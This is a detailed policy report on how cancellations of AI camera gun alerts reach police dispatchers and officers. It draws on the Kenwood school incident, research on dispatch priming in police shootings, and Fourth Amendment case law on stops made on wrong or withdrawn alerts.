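A live check works best if the alert's status appears in the dispatch software, and alarm companies already have a way to put information there. The Automated Secure Alarm Protocol, often called ASAP-to-PSAP, sends alarms directly from a monitoring centre's computers to a dispatch centre's CAD system. The Monitoring Association's *Guideline for Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS-01) Integration Within Automated Secure Alarm Protocol* (2023) sets out the steps:

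1. The monitoring centre sends the alarm.
2. The CAD system accepts it and assigns it a unique event number.
3. The CAD system returns an acknowledgement containing that number.
4. The alarm appears in the dispatcher's queue.
5. Either side can then send updates tied to the number.

The first three steps typically take less than five seconds. The updates can include cancellations, according to *ASAP to the PSAP* (2019), published by the Association of Public-Safety Communications Officials (APCO). Each update carries the event number, so the dispatcher knows which alarm it concerns.

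Telephone calls are much slower. In APCO's *Automated Secure Alarm Protocol Reduces 9-1-1 Processing & Responses Times* (2011), Bill Hobgood wrote that handling an alarm by telephone often took between a minute and a half and three minutes, and that some companies complained of waiting on hold for ten minutes or more. If a company waits that long to report a cancellation, the police could easily arrive first. Hobgood also reported that two Virginia dispatch centres had received more than 13,000 alarms through the new system without a mistake, though he helped run the project, so that count deserves some caution.

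The system still handles cancellations weakly because updates in the version that The Monitoring Association describes are free text, which a dispatcher has to read and act on. APCO's *2.101.3-2021 Alarm Monitoring Company to Emergency Communications Center (ECC)* (2021) introduces a newer version with more data fields and a way to mark an alarm as verified, but in December 2023 it was not in use and had no scheduled start date. A police department that adopts the system for gun alerts should ask for a cancellation that changes the status of the call on the screen rather than one that only adds a line of text below it.

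The protocol also doesn't cover reports made outside the link between a monitoring centre and a dispatch centre. The Kenwood report went from a principal to a resource officer to a precinct, with no event number attached. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends that cancellations enter the dispatch system automatically and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. Both are needed, because a dispatcher can't find a cancellation that isn't in the system.

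### Acknowledgement and read-back

An *acknowledgement* is a reply confirming that a message has arrived. An automatic acknowledgement shows only that a computer received the message, so the sender also needs to know whether a person has read it.

Getting every recipient to read a cancellation in time becomes harder as the number of recipients grows. If each of fifteen people independently has a 95 percent chance of reading it in time, the chance that all fifteen do is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 percent. With three recipients, it is about 86 percent. Sending alerts to fewer people therefore makes cancellations more reliable, and it also removes possible side channels.

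Everyone who can send police should have to acknowledge a cancellation personally, and the reviewer's screen should show who has not. If one of them has not done so after thirty seconds, the reviewer or a deputy should ring them. A teacher with an awareness-only notice does not have to acknowledge the cancellation, and only needs the notice to change on the screen.

On the telephone or radio, the recipient should repeat the important part of a message so that the sender can correct it, a practice called *read-back*. Suppose a reviewer tells a dispatcher that alert 4471 at the high school is cancelled because the object is a food packet. If the dispatcher only replies "OK", the reviewer cannot tell whether he misheard "cancelled" as "confirmed". The dispatcher should instead reply that alert 4471 is cancelled and that he is recalling two cars, so the reviewer knows he understood the message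 and how he is acting on it.

### Recalling officers who have already left

A live check shows an alert's status only at the moment of the check. Suppose a reviewer verifies an alert at 3:05, and at 3:08 a coach explains that the rifle belongs to the school's drill team. The reviewer cancels the alert, but officers are already driving to the school. The cancellation now has to work as a *recall*, an order to end a response that has begun.

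The status change should trigger an alarm on the screen of the dispatcher handling the call. The dispatcher then calls every unit by name on the radio, and each one reads the recall back. If a unit doesn't answer, the dispatcher keeps trying and asks a supervisor or a nearby unit to help. The status should also appear on the cars' computers, but a driver may not be looking at the screen.

A recall should go to every police car that received the alarm, not only the assigned ones. Hobgood wrote that Richmond, Virginia, copied high-priority alarms to the computers in all its police cars, so that officers could head towards the address before a dispatcher called them. If the dispatcher recalls only the assigned cars, the message will miss any other officer who set out after seeing the alarm.

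A recall withdraws only the alert. If a parent has meanwhile reported seeing a man with a pistol in the car park, sending officers home would be dangerous. The dispatcher should instead tell them that the alert is cancelled and that they are now responding to the parent's report.

Reviewers also need to know that a response is under way, or they won't realise that anyone needs recalling. According to Bureau of AI, the Kenwood students allege that none of the officers told of the cancellation intervened. It is unclear whether any of them knew that a patrol had set out. Dispatch software could notify the duty reviewer whenever someone opens a weapons call for a school with a recent alert.

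### Who may override a cancellation

Reviewers can cancel an alert by mistake, so there has to be a way to act on a cancelled alert. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This rule is sensible as long as it doesn't give the reviewer who made the mistake a veto. A second authorised reviewer should be able to reopen the alert and verify it after trying to reach the first. If no second reviewer is available, a police supervisor with the training and authority to review alerts could do it.

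An override should normally rest on evidence that the first reviewer didn't have:

- video from another camera or a later moment that shows part of a gun
- information that contradicts the reason for the cancellation, such as the theatre teacher saying that no play is on
- a report from someone who has seen the person and can describe the object

A higher confidence score is not new evidence, and neither are more calls about the same picture.

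A principal who looks at the original clip may notice a trigger guard that the reviewer missed. This new observation could be right even though the clip isn't new, so the principal should ring the duty reviewer, who can reopen the alert and look for that detail. If it is there, a second reviewer can verify the alert within seconds. This is slower than texting a police officer, but it lets someone who has seen the other evidence check the observation.

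An override is necessary only when the cancelled alert is still the reason for sending officers. Police don't need one to respond to a witness or to gunfire.

### Kenwood under three designs

From the times in Baltimore County Public Schools' account, we can work out how events at Kenwood might have unfolded under different designs. The first column is close to what happened. The other two differ from it only in how the cancellation travels.

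| Time | Second text message | Live status on every notice | Live check before dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 | The alert goes out | The alert goes out | The alert goes out |
| 7:05–7:06 | Reviewers cancel it, and another text follows | Reviewers cancel it, and every notice changes to "cancelled" | Reviewers cancel it, and the police can see the new status |
| 7:17 | The principal misses the cancellation and reports the alert | The principal sees "cancelled" above the picture and stops | The principal still misses it and reports the alert |
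| After 7:17 | The resource officer calls the precinct, which sends police | Nobody calls the police | The precinct looks up the alert and sends nobody |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | Nobody arrives | Nobody arrives |

Live status stops the response earliest, at 7:17, without involving the police. But it depends on the principal opening the live notice. If the principal had taken a screenshot at 7:05, before the reviewers finished, and sent it at 7:17, it would not have shown the cancellation, and the response could have gone ahead.

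The live check stops the response later, but it still works when the alert is forwarded as a screenshot. It would also have helped when the principal's doubt didn't reach the responding officers. According to Bureau of AI, the principal's text to the resource officer reportedly described the object as "maybe not" a gun, yet the officers set out for a suspicious person with a weapon. If the precinct had looked up the alert, it would have learned that three reviewers had already settled whether the object was a gun.

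The check could still fail if the resource officer reported a person with a weapon and didn't mention a camera. The precinct's software should therefore search for recent alerts as soon as someone enters the school's address. If it finds a cancelled one, the call taker must ask whether anyone has seen a gun, because someone could have seen one at 7:17 even though the alert was cancelled at 7:06. The search must also be available wherever someone can send a police car. The Kenwood call went to a precinct, so a check available only at the county's 911 centre might not have happened.

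## What officers are told and what they check on arrival

Officers driving to an AI alert may know only a sentence or two about it. At Kenwood, the software allegedly gave an object a 90 percent score, and nineteen minutes later officers arrived to look for "a suspicious person with a weapon". That description was a much stronger claim than the score, though nobody had found any new evidence to support it.

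### How doubt disappears from a message

The table traces the Kenwood alert from the software to the patrol cars, using the school district's timeline, the students' allegations and press accounts.

| Hand-off | What the recipient got | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software to Omnilert's reviewers | A picture and a score, allegedly 90 percent | How often objects with that score turn out to be guns |
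| Omnilert's reviewers to the district and police | The picture, a clip and the camera's location | How sure the reviewers were |
| Principal to resource officer | Allegedly a screenshot, and reportedly a text that the object was "maybe not" a gun | The clip and the cancellation |
| Resource officer to precinct | A telephone call and, allegedly, the screenshot | Possibly the principal's doubt |
| Precinct to officers | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Apparently the age of the picture and any remaining doubt |

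The resource officer may have left out the "maybe not", or the precinct may have heard it and shortened the message. The wording in the last row comes from the district, so the officers may have heard more. One of them allegedly told the students "it's the Omnilert", which would mean at least one officer knew by then that a camera system was behind the call. If the officers knew this before they arrived, it did not lead them to look at the picture first.

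Doubt about an alert can easily get lost even if everybody is fairly careful. If four people relay the alert in turn, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of passing on a "maybe", the "maybe" reaches the officers only 41 percent of the time.

Dispatch software makes this worse because it requires a category. Gillooly (2020), in *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public*, explains that a call-taker must assign each call an incident type from a set list, and each type has its own priority. Gillooly, who has worked as a 911 call-taker, adds that call-takers are trained to prefer sending too much help over too little. A call-taker who hears "it might be a gun" therefore has good reasons to enter it as a gun.

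Her main example is the arrest of Henry Louis Gates Jr., a Harvard professor, at his own home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in July 2009. His front door had jammed, and he and his driver were pushing it open. A woman called 911 and said she didn't know what was happening. She had noticed two suitcases and suggested the men might live there. The call-taker asked whether they might have been breaking in, and she again said she didn't know. He then asked which apartment they "broke into".

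The dispatcher told officers that there was a possible break-in and that two suspects had "barged their way into the home" and had suitcases. The caller had mentioned the suitcases as a sign of innocence, but the officers didn't hear that, so the suitcases suggested burglary. The sergeant drove the wrong way down a one-way street to get there. An AI alert can lose its context in the same way. A reviewer might mention a tactical vest because it looks like part of a costume, and an officer who hears only "tactical vest" will expect a gunman.

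The consequences were far worse in Cleveland in November 2014, when a caller reported someone with a gun in a park. The caller said the person was "probably a juvenile" and the gun "probably fake", but according to Gillooly, the dispatcher did not relay either detail to the responding officer. The officer shot Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old with an airsoft pistol, within seconds of arriving.

Beyond these single cases, there is broader evidence that officers adopt the dispatch centre's view of a call. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) summarises a later study in which Gillooly analysed more than 20,000 mental health and assault calls to a dispatch centre in Michigan. Some of the 31 call-takers were much more likely than others to give similar calls a high priority. If the dispatch centre had coded a call as high priority, officers at the scene were about 42 percentage points more likely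 to do so too. Gillooly found that features of the calls, such as the type of problem and the neighbourhood, did not predict how readily the call-taker assigned a high priority, so the difference probably doesn't just reflect more dangerous calls. But the study measured how officers coded incidents, and the Council says a link to the use of force still needs testing.

Gillooly (2019) notes that a high priority also brings more police cars, driving faster, with officers who expect danger before they arrive.

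### What the source label should keep

Gillooly proposes a box in the dispatch software that a call-taker can tick when a caller is very unsure. A source label applies the same idea to AI alerts. It stays with the call, so nobody has to remember the doubt and repeat it. It should contain:

- the kind of sensor, and the time of the picture or sound
- the reviewer's role and answer ("yes", "no" or "cannot tell"), with the reason
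- the alert's current status, and when someone last checked it
- the likeliest harmless explanation, if the reviewer has named one
- a link to the picture and clip

Suppose a camera at a school flags a dark object in a student's hand, and the reviewer cannot tell what it is. Without a label, the radio message might be:

> "Cars 12 and 14, respond to Eastfield High School, front entrance, for a suspicious person with a weapon."

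With a label, it could be:

> "Cars 12 and 14, AI camera alert at Eastfield High School. No one has confirmed or ruled out a weapon. The reviewer can't tell; it may be a phone. The alert was still open at 7:06. The picture on your screen, taken at 7:04, shows a male in a grey hoodie at the front entrance. Wait on Oak Street, out of sight."

The second message takes perhaps fifteen seconds longer to read out, which matters on a busy channel. The dispatcher should start by saying where the alert came from and that nobody has confirmed a weapon, so that officers hear both even if someone interrupts. The description of the student can go to the cars' computers as text.

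A label can also make a message more urgent. If the reviewer had seen a rifle clearly, the dispatcher would say that a school reviewer had confirmed a rifle at 7:05, with the stock against the man's shoulder and a magazine visible. Officers would learn much more from this than from "a person with a weapon".

If a witness then calls to report seeing a pistol, the dispatcher should add this to the label and keep the first entry, so that the officers know they have two sources.

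### Paul Taylor's experiment on dispatch priming

*Dispatch priming* is the effect that information from a dispatcher has on what officers later see and do. In a randomised experiment with 306 serving officers, Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, tested how this information affects decisions to shoot (*Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, 2019).

Police1's *How 'dispatch priming' can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes an experiment with officers from 18 agencies in two states, who had an average of 11 years' experience. Each officer stood alone in front of a simulator screen with a laser pistol and heard about a possible trespasser, a man walking around a house and looking in the windows. About a third of the officers heard nothing more. The rest heard an update on the way that the man appeared to be either holding a gun or talking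 on a cell phone.

The screen then showed a man facing the officer with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he quickly pulled out an object and pointed it at the officer. The object was a phone for about half of the officers and a handgun for the rest.

| What the update said | Officers who shot the man with the phone | Officers who shot the man with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| He appeared to be holding a gun | 62% | 100% |
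| No update | 28% | 100% |
| He appeared to be talking on a cell phone | 6% | 100% |

When the man had a phone, a wrong update more than doubled the rate of mistaken shootings, and a correct one cut it by more than three quarters. Each of the three groups that saw the phone had about 50 officers, so the 34-point gap between the wrong-update and no-update groups has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The effect is large even at the low end of that range.

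In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), Taylor attributes the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an existing belief and overlook what doesn't. The officers used what they had heard to interpret an ambiguous movement, which is reasonable when the information is right. Taylor rejects the idea that officers simply protect themselves whenever they are unsure, because the update about the phone would then have made little difference.

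In the experiment's update, officers heard only that the man "appeared to be" holding a gun, and most of them still shot him, though he was holding a phone. An honest dispatcher might describe an unverified alert in similar words, so adding "appears" or "possible" to a message may do little to protect anyone. From a source label, officers would at least learn why there is doubt and have something to check, though Taylor did not test one.

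### Replications and criticism

Taylor's simulator experiment shows how a false report affects officers who already face a sudden, threatening gesture and cannot step behind a car, call out or wait. Its 62 percent error rate applies to that situation and does not mean that officers would shoot 62 percent of people with phones.

Other studies looking for the same effect have had mixed results. In *Virtual reality for law enforcement training*, Potts, Hawken and colleagues (2022) put 77 volunteers at a policing conference into a virtual-reality scene with a strange man who held either a gun or a phone. A priming message had no significant effect on their responses. But only about half of the volunteers worked in law enforcement, and each of the four conditions had only about 19 people. A study of that size could easily miss an effect as large as Taylor's, so it is weak evidence against his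 finding.

In *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac found a smaller effect with a simpler task. In their first study, 51 officers and 102 students looked at photographs of men holding guns or harmless objects and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before half of the pictures, a message said that the man was armed. He was armed in three quarters of those pictures and in one quarter of the rest.

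Participants were more likely to shoot after an "armed" message, whether or not the message was correct. They wrongly shot 20 percent of unarmed men after a false "armed" message, compared with 15 percent when there was no weapon message. They failed to shoot 16 percent of armed men after a correct message, compared with 22 percent when there was none. These figures combine officers with students, who made more errors overall, and pressing a button in response to a photograph is very different from meeting a person.

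Race could also affect these decisions. Johnson and colleagues found no racial bias in the errors when participants received information in advance, and Forepaugh (2020), in *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, found that the threat in the dispatch message mattered more than the suspect's race. However, *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* tested 659 Milwaukee officers and found that they were more likely to mistakenly shoot unarmed suspects who were Black than those who were white, but only if the suspects were not behaving antagonistically. This is worrying for gun alerts because someone flagged by mistake will often be standing around calmly, as the students at Kenwood were.

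Together, the studies give good reason to think that a false report of a gun makes a mistaken shooting more likely, but they don't show how much more likely in real police encounters.

### The boy with fireworks in Chicago

At about 11:30 p.m. on 25 January 2024, three Chicago officers in a marked car responded to a ShotSpotter gunshot alert near the 8500 block of South Winchester Avenue, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police officer fired gun toward boy after hearing fireworks, COPA says* (2024).

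The official account comes from the Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA, 2024), which investigates shootings by the city's police. The officers saw a boy standing near a house. As one officer got out of the car, there was a loud bang, and the officer fired in the boy's direction but missed. The bang was a firework. Nobody had used a gun against the officers, and investigators recovered no weapon.

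Press descriptions of the body-camera footage differ slightly from this. WBBM Newsradio's *Oversight agency reveals CPD officer fired weapon at boy who lit firework* describes the officers walking through an alley at the time of the bang, and HuffPost describes them searching with flashlights and then running towards the noise before one of them fires. One officer may have been getting out of the car while the others were already on foot. This matters because officers who had begun a search had more opportunity to find cover first.

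This looks like dispatch priming outside the laboratory, but the alert may not have caused the shot, since a sudden bang in the dark might have startled an officer on any call. COPA's statement does not explain what set off the sensors. If it was an earlier firework, the second bang would have seemed to confirm the alert even though both were harmless.

The officers also knew that they were responding to a gunshot detector, so a label naming only the sensor would have added nothing. It might have helped more to tell them that fireworks could explain the alert, and that in an earlier audit only about one in ten Chicago alerts had led to recorded evidence of a gun crime.

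### Checks on arrival

Taylor accepts that dispatchers will always pass on reports of weapons and that officers will always use them. He advises choosing tactics that give officers more time before they have to decide. Officers responding to an AI alert can use that time to make four checks.

**Officers should look at the image before they arrive.** A passenger can do this on the way, and an officer driving alone can stop a street away for ten seconds. The screen should first show the whole frame without the software's box, because a box marked "gun" can prime an officer just as a radio message can. The officer should note the person's clothes, who else is in the picture, and whether the object has any feature that only a gun would have.

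Immediately before leaving the car, an officer should **ask whether the alert is still live**, even if the dispatcher checked when sending the call. If nobody can say, the officers should treat the alert as unverified and keep watching.

**Officers should observe from cover.** A solid wall or the engine end of a car protects them if the gun is real. It also protects the person they are watching, because officers who feel safer can wait longer before acting. They should look at the person's hands and at how other people nearby are behaving. People who have just seen a gun would probably react, so four teenagers chatting at a picnic table are evidence that there is no gun, though not proof. Someone watching the school's cameras can describe what the person did after the flagged frame.

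**Officers should use the least forceful way to find out whether the person has a gun.** A phone call is often enough. A coach may know who is waiting for a ride, and a reviewer may find a later frame in which the student is eating from the object flagged as a gun. School staff should not walk up to the person to check, because they would be taking a risk that the armed officers had chosen not to take. If the officers have to speak to the person, one of them can do it from cover. They can keep their guns holstered or pointed at the ground as long as nobody has seen a weapon.

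The order "Show me your hands!" can make a frightened teenager pull a phone out of a pocket, which is almost exactly what the man did in Taylor's video. "Stay still and don't reach for anything" is safer, and the officer can then ask for one slow movement at a time. An order to stay still may already amount to a stop, for which the police need legal grounds.

Officers may not be able to complete all of these checks if there is no cover, it is too dark to see the person's hands, or the person is walking towards a crowded gym. In the last case, they may have to approach before they know what the object is, and the picture then helps them find the right person. The checks should not delay officers who hear a shot or see a gun, because the response ladder already allows them to confront the person.

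### What police do about swatting

Police already deal with unverified reports of extreme danger in the form of hoax calls, known as swatting. In December 2017 a man in Los Angeles told police in Wichita, Kansas, that he had shot his father and was holding his family hostage. Officers surrounded the address he gave. Andrew Finch, who lived there and had nothing to do with the call, came to the front door. The officers had cover and distance, but they still believed the caller's story, and one of them shot Finch dead from across the street.

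Dispatchers can look for signs of a hoax without holding back the response. They can check whether the call came in on a non-emergency line or from an internet number, ring the caller back, ask for details that someone in the building would know, and telephone the address. Seattle also lets residents who fear swatting register their address. Officers still respond to a call about a registered address in case the report is true, but they hear about the concern on the way. This works much like a source label, because it tells officers why the report might be false.

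An unverified AI alert should in one respect be easier to handle than a hoax call, because it comes with a picture that anyone can examine, while a hoaxer can invent consistent answers to a dispatcher's questions. But the picture also creates a danger that many hoaxes lack, because it directs officers to a particular person who is actually there and holding something.

A hoaxer could also combine the two by calling a precinct, claiming to work for a school and saying that its cameras have flagged a rifle. A precinct that acts on such calls without checking for the alert would be easy to fool. A missing alert is a warning sign, but the system may be down or the caller may have got the school's name wrong, so the dispatcher should ring the school on a number already on file.

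### Could a label make officers careless?

The most serious objection to labelling is that officers who hear "AI alert" will expect another false alarm, like the bag of chips, and be less careful when someone does have a gun. COPA's *Final Summary Report* (2024) describes an alert that led officers to a gunman eight days before the fireworks case. At about 1:46 a.m. on 17 January, two Chicago officers had driven to a ShotSpotter alert and stopped their car when a person came out from behind a building and fired at them.

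The experiments give the objection some support. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, participants missed more armed men when they had received no weapon message. In Taylor's simulator, every officer shot the man with the gun, whatever update they had received. But Taylor observed, without reporting measurements, that officers who expected a phone fired much later, a delay that could get an officer killed.

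However, the officers who reacted late had heard that the man seemed to be on the phone, a specific and reassuring claim. A good source label states that nobody has confirmed or ruled out a weapon, which is closer to what Taylor's control group knew. The label should never read "probably false", even if most alerts are false.

Leaving the label off can also make officers careless. Suppose a precinct receives 20 witness reports of guns in a year, 10 of them correct, and 80 AI alerts, one of them correct. If all of them appear as "person with a weapon", 11 of the 100 calls are real, and officers will learn to expect nothing even when a witness has seen a pistol. With labels, officers can see that witness reports are right half the time.

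Cover reduces the danger from any remaining carelessness. An officer who reacts half a second late is in much less danger behind a car than in the open, so the rule for an unconfirmed alert should be to slow down, stay behind cover and never skip precautions.

Police departments could test the objection by repeating Taylor's experiment with another group of officers who hear "AI camera alert, no person has confirmed a weapon". They could record how many officers shoot the man with the phone and how quickly officers respond to the man with the gun. If the label prevented mistaken shootings but slowed officers down dangerously, departments could change the wording and run the test again before using it on patrol.

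## When police may stop someone on a wrong or withdrawn alert

A stop can be lawful even if the alert behind it was wrong, because American courts judge officers by what they knew at the time. Courts decide separately whether the stop was lawful, whether prosecutors may use anything the police found, and whether anyone has to pay damages, so an unlawful stop may have no legal consequences for the police. Officers found no gun on the four students at Kenwood and nobody prosecuted them over one, so their case is about lawfulness and damages.

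### What police need for a stop and for an arrest

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police *seize* someone when a reasonable person in the same position would not feel free to leave. If an officer behind a car tells a student to stay still and the student obeys, that is usually a seizure, even if nobody touches the student.

A *Terry stop*, named after a 1968 Supreme Court case, is a short seizure to investigate a possible crime. It requires *reasonable suspicion*, meaning specific facts that suggest the person is involved in a crime. If the facts also suggest that the person is armed and dangerous, the officer may pat down their outer clothing. An arrest requires *probable cause*, which courts often describe as a fair probability that the person has committed a crime.

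Courts avoid putting exact numbers on these standards. A guide for California police and prosecutors, the Alameda County District Attorney's Office's *Principles of Probable Cause and Reasonable Suspicion*, equates reasonable suspicion with a "moderate chance", which can be considerably less than 50 percent. The guide's preferred test is whether the circumstances were "consistent with" a crime, but that is too loose for gun alerts, since a bag of chips held at the hip is consistent with a gun. In Baltimore County, fewer than one in a hundred of the alerts that reached the district required police, which is hard to call a moderate chance. A clear picture of a rifle is much better evidence than an alert alone, so an officer's grounds for a stop should come from what the picture shows, not from the fact that software sent it.

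No fixed line separates a stop from an arrest. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, said that drawing guns and using handcuffs will ordinarily violate the Fourth Amendment if police have only reasonable suspicion. It had allowed such methods in special circumstances, such as these:

- The person is uncooperative, or does something that suggests danger or flight.
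- The police have information that the person is currently armed.
- The stop closely follows a violent crime.
- The police have information that a possibly violent crime is about to happen.

The court also considers how specific the information is and how heavily the officers outnumber the suspects. Police can argue that a gun alert, unlike a stolen-car alert, is information that someone is armed. They could argue this about Kenwood, but their information came from a picture that three reviewers had rejected, and about eight officers faced four teenagers who were doing as they were told.

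### A gun tip that nobody had checked

An unreviewed alert resembles an anonymous tip, and the leading case on gun tips is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). In October 1995 an anonymous caller told Miami-Dade police that a young Black man in a plaid shirt was standing at a particular bus stop with a gun. Two officers found three young Black men there, one in a plaid shirt. They saw no gun and nobody behaving oddly. One officer frisked the fifteen-year-old in the plaid shirt and took a gun from his pocket.

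The Court held that the stop and frisk were unlawful. Finding the gun could not justify the search, because the officers had no sound reason to expect it beforehand. The caller's accurate description of the boy only helped the officers identify him, and they also needed some reason to believe the accusation. Florida asked for an exception for tips about guns, and the Court refused, partly because anyone could then have an enemy searched by making a false call.

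An unchecked AI alert has much the same weakness. Officers who find a boy in a grey hoodie at the front entrance have confirmed the description but have learned nothing about what is in his hand.

Some differences favour the police. A camera company isn't anonymous, and it sends a picture that officers can examine. The Court also left open whether public safety officials may make protective searches on weaker evidence in places such as schools and airports, where people can expect less privacy. A police department could argue that they may do so when there is a possible gun at a school. But a decision to allow a pat-down on weak evidence would not necessarily allow officers to point guns at students and handcuff them.

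Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, noted that Florida had given the Court no data on how reliable anonymous tips are. Police can produce such data for AI alerts, though it may not help them. In Roseville, California, number-plate cameras sent 1,427 alerts over two years about cars listed as stolen or used in a felony. Of these, 71 percent were misreadings, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The institute, a law firm, sues cities over these cameras, so it has an interest in publicising the cameras' mistakes.

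In 2020, the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a police stop of a car leaving a street where ShotSpotter had reported gunfire. But police had also received 911 calls about the shots, and the court doubted that a single ShotSpotter alert would have been enough to justify the stop.

### "Another officer told us"

Baltimore County Police defended the officers at Kenwood by referring to "the information provided at the time". To show that a stop was lawful, a defence of this kind needs several premises:

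1. Another police officer reported that the person had a weapon.
2. Officers may act on a colleague's report without knowing the evidence for it.
3. The officer who made the report had reasonable suspicion.
4. The responding officers had no good reason to doubt the report or check it first.
5. They did no more to the person than that suspicion allowed.
6. Therefore, the stop was lawful.

The route an alert takes determines whether another officer made the report. At Kenwood, the school resource officer made the report by calling the precinct. If a vendor sends an alert straight to a 911 centre, no officer has vouched for it, so the police have to show that the alert itself was reliable.

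The second premise is sound. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), police in St. Bernard, Ohio, had issued a flyer saying they wanted to question Thomas Hensley, after an informant told them he drove the getaway car in an armed robbery. Officers in Covington, Kentucky, who had read or heard the flyer, stopped him while their dispatcher was still checking for a warrant. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the stop, reasoning that officers often have to act quickly and can't question their colleagues about the basis for every report.

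Someone in the chain must still have evidence that justifies the stop. The Supreme Court added that a stop violates the Fourth Amendment if it relies on a flyer that police issued without reasonable suspicion, though the officers who made the stop may have a good-faith defence if someone sues them.

This rule builds on *Whiteley v. Warden, Wyoming State Penitentiary* (1971). A sheriff acting on a tip about a burglary obtained a warrant without telling the judge about the tip, then put out a statewide radio bulletin. Police in Laramie stopped the two men it described and found old coins from the burglary in their car. The Supreme Court said the Laramie officers were entitled to act on the bulletin, but it held the arrest unlawful because the sheriff had never shown probable cause. Relaying the bulletin added no evidence, and the officers had confirmed the car and the men's appearance but nothing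 that connected the men to the burglary.

A court would have to ask what grounds the resource officer had at Kenwood. A named principal had reported a possible gun, and the officer allegedly had a picture in which Omnilert still thinks the object looks like a gun. A judge could find this enough for a brief stop. But the picture was at least thirteen minutes old, the principal had reportedly written "maybe not", and a member of the same police department had helped cancel the alert.

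Neither *Whiteley* nor *Hensley* decides whether a court should count one police employee's knowledge of a cancellation against a colleague who didn't know about it. There is a good argument that it should, because otherwise a department could make its stops easier to defend by not telling its officers about cancellations.

### The number plate that nobody read

The fourth premise, that the officers had no good reason to check, was the main dispute in *Green*. One night in March 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread Denise Green's plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, which belonged to a stolen grey GMC truck. Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. The officers in the camera car couldn't read the blurred photograph and already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the hit to their colleagues. They didn't say whether they had checked the plate by eye.

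Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard the radio traffic, including the description of the truck. He followed the Lexus and stopped behind it at a red light but did not read the whole plate. After other officers arrived, he pulled Green over. By her account, as many as six officers took part. They pointed handguns and a shotgun at her, and Kim handcuffed her while she knelt. He checked the full plate and learned of the mistake only after searching her and her car.

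The trial judge ruled for Kim, reasoning that Kim could assume his colleagues had confirmed the plate because they had not said otherwise. The Ninth Circuit reversed and left the matter to a jury, which could find it unreasonable to treat silence as confirmation, especially when the car on the road didn't match the car in the record. The court also said officers have a continuing duty to ask questions if a report lacks important details.

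*Green* does not hold that Kim broke the law. San Francisco also conceded that an unconfirmed hit is not enough for a stop, so the court did not hear the opposing argument. The city would have had difficulty arguing otherwise because it trained officers to verify every hit by looking at the plate and checking the record.

The Kenwood officers may have had less warning than Kim, who could see that the car didn't match. "A suspicious person with a weapon" sounds like a complete report from a witness. Officers who hear less about where a report came from can more easily defend relying on it. A source label would give them a reason to check, and a lawyer could later ask why they didn't. But leaving out the label doesn't make the stop lawful if the officer who made the report lacked reasonable suspicion.

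### How much force a report can justify

In *Hensley*, one officer approached the car with his revolver drawn and pointed into the air. The Supreme Court found the officers' conduct well within the permissible range because the flyer had described Hensley as armed and dangerous, so a report of a weapon can justify a drawn gun. The Court also said that a stop must not be significantly more intrusive than the evidence of the department that issued the report would allow. If the resource officer at Kenwood had grounds only to ask a student what was in his hand, the precinct's officers couldn't handcuff the student on those same grounds.

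Suspicion of a violent crime does not always justify drawing guns on someone and handcuffing them. In *Green*, the Ninth Circuit discusses an earlier case in which police stopped two men who fitted the description of suspects in nineteen armed robberies. The court found the drawn guns and handcuffs unjustified because the men cooperated and nothing about them suggested danger.

Courts also consider what alternatives the officers had. San Francisco trains its police to point their weapons at the ground when the threat doesn't call for more, and the officers could have done that with Green. By her account, several kept aiming at her after she was handcuffed. The justification for force can disappear during a stop, so officers have to reconsider it as they learn more. At Kenwood, the case for keeping a student in handcuffs became much weaker once a search found no gun.

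### Arrests on withdrawn warrants

Arrest warrants sometimes stay in police computers after courts withdraw them. In January 1991, a Phoenix officer stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way down a one-way street. The patrol car's computer showed a warrant, so the officer arrested him and found marijuana. A judge had quashed the warrant 17 days earlier, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Arizona v. Evans* (1995).

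The interval was longer in *Herring v. United States* (2009). An Alabama investigator asked whether Bennie Dean Herring had any outstanding warrants, and a clerk in the next county found one in her database. When she went to get the paper copy, she learned that the court had recalled the warrant five months earlier. She sent a correction within 10 to 15 minutes, but officers had already arrested Herring and found drugs and a pistol. Hit confirmation, the check described earlier, can prevent such an arrest only if officers wait for the result.

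Both sides in *Herring* agreed that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment, although the officers who made it had done nothing improper. The Supreme Court still let prosecutors use the evidence. Under the *exclusionary rule*, courts can bar evidence that police obtained by violating the Constitution, but the Court applies the rule only where it would usefully deter misconduct. In *Evans* it thought excluding the marijuana would not make court clerks more careful. In *Herring* police staff made the mistake, but the Court called it isolated negligence. It said exclusion would be justified if the police were reckless in maintaining their warrant system.

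Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Herring* with three colleagues, replied that excluding evidence is often the only effective remedy for an unlawful search, and that bad records would burden innocent people. Her argument has force, because a department that loses a prosecution over an old record has a reason to fix its database. But excluding evidence does not directly help someone like Taki Allen, who had nothing for the police to find.

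| Case | Was the stop or arrest lawful? | Could prosecutors use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| *Whiteley* (1971) | No, because the sheriff hadn't shown probable cause | No |
| *Hensley* (1985) | Yes, because the police who issued the flyer had reasonable suspicion | Yes |
| *Evans* (1995) | The Court treated the arrest as unlawful | Yes, if a court clerk made the error |
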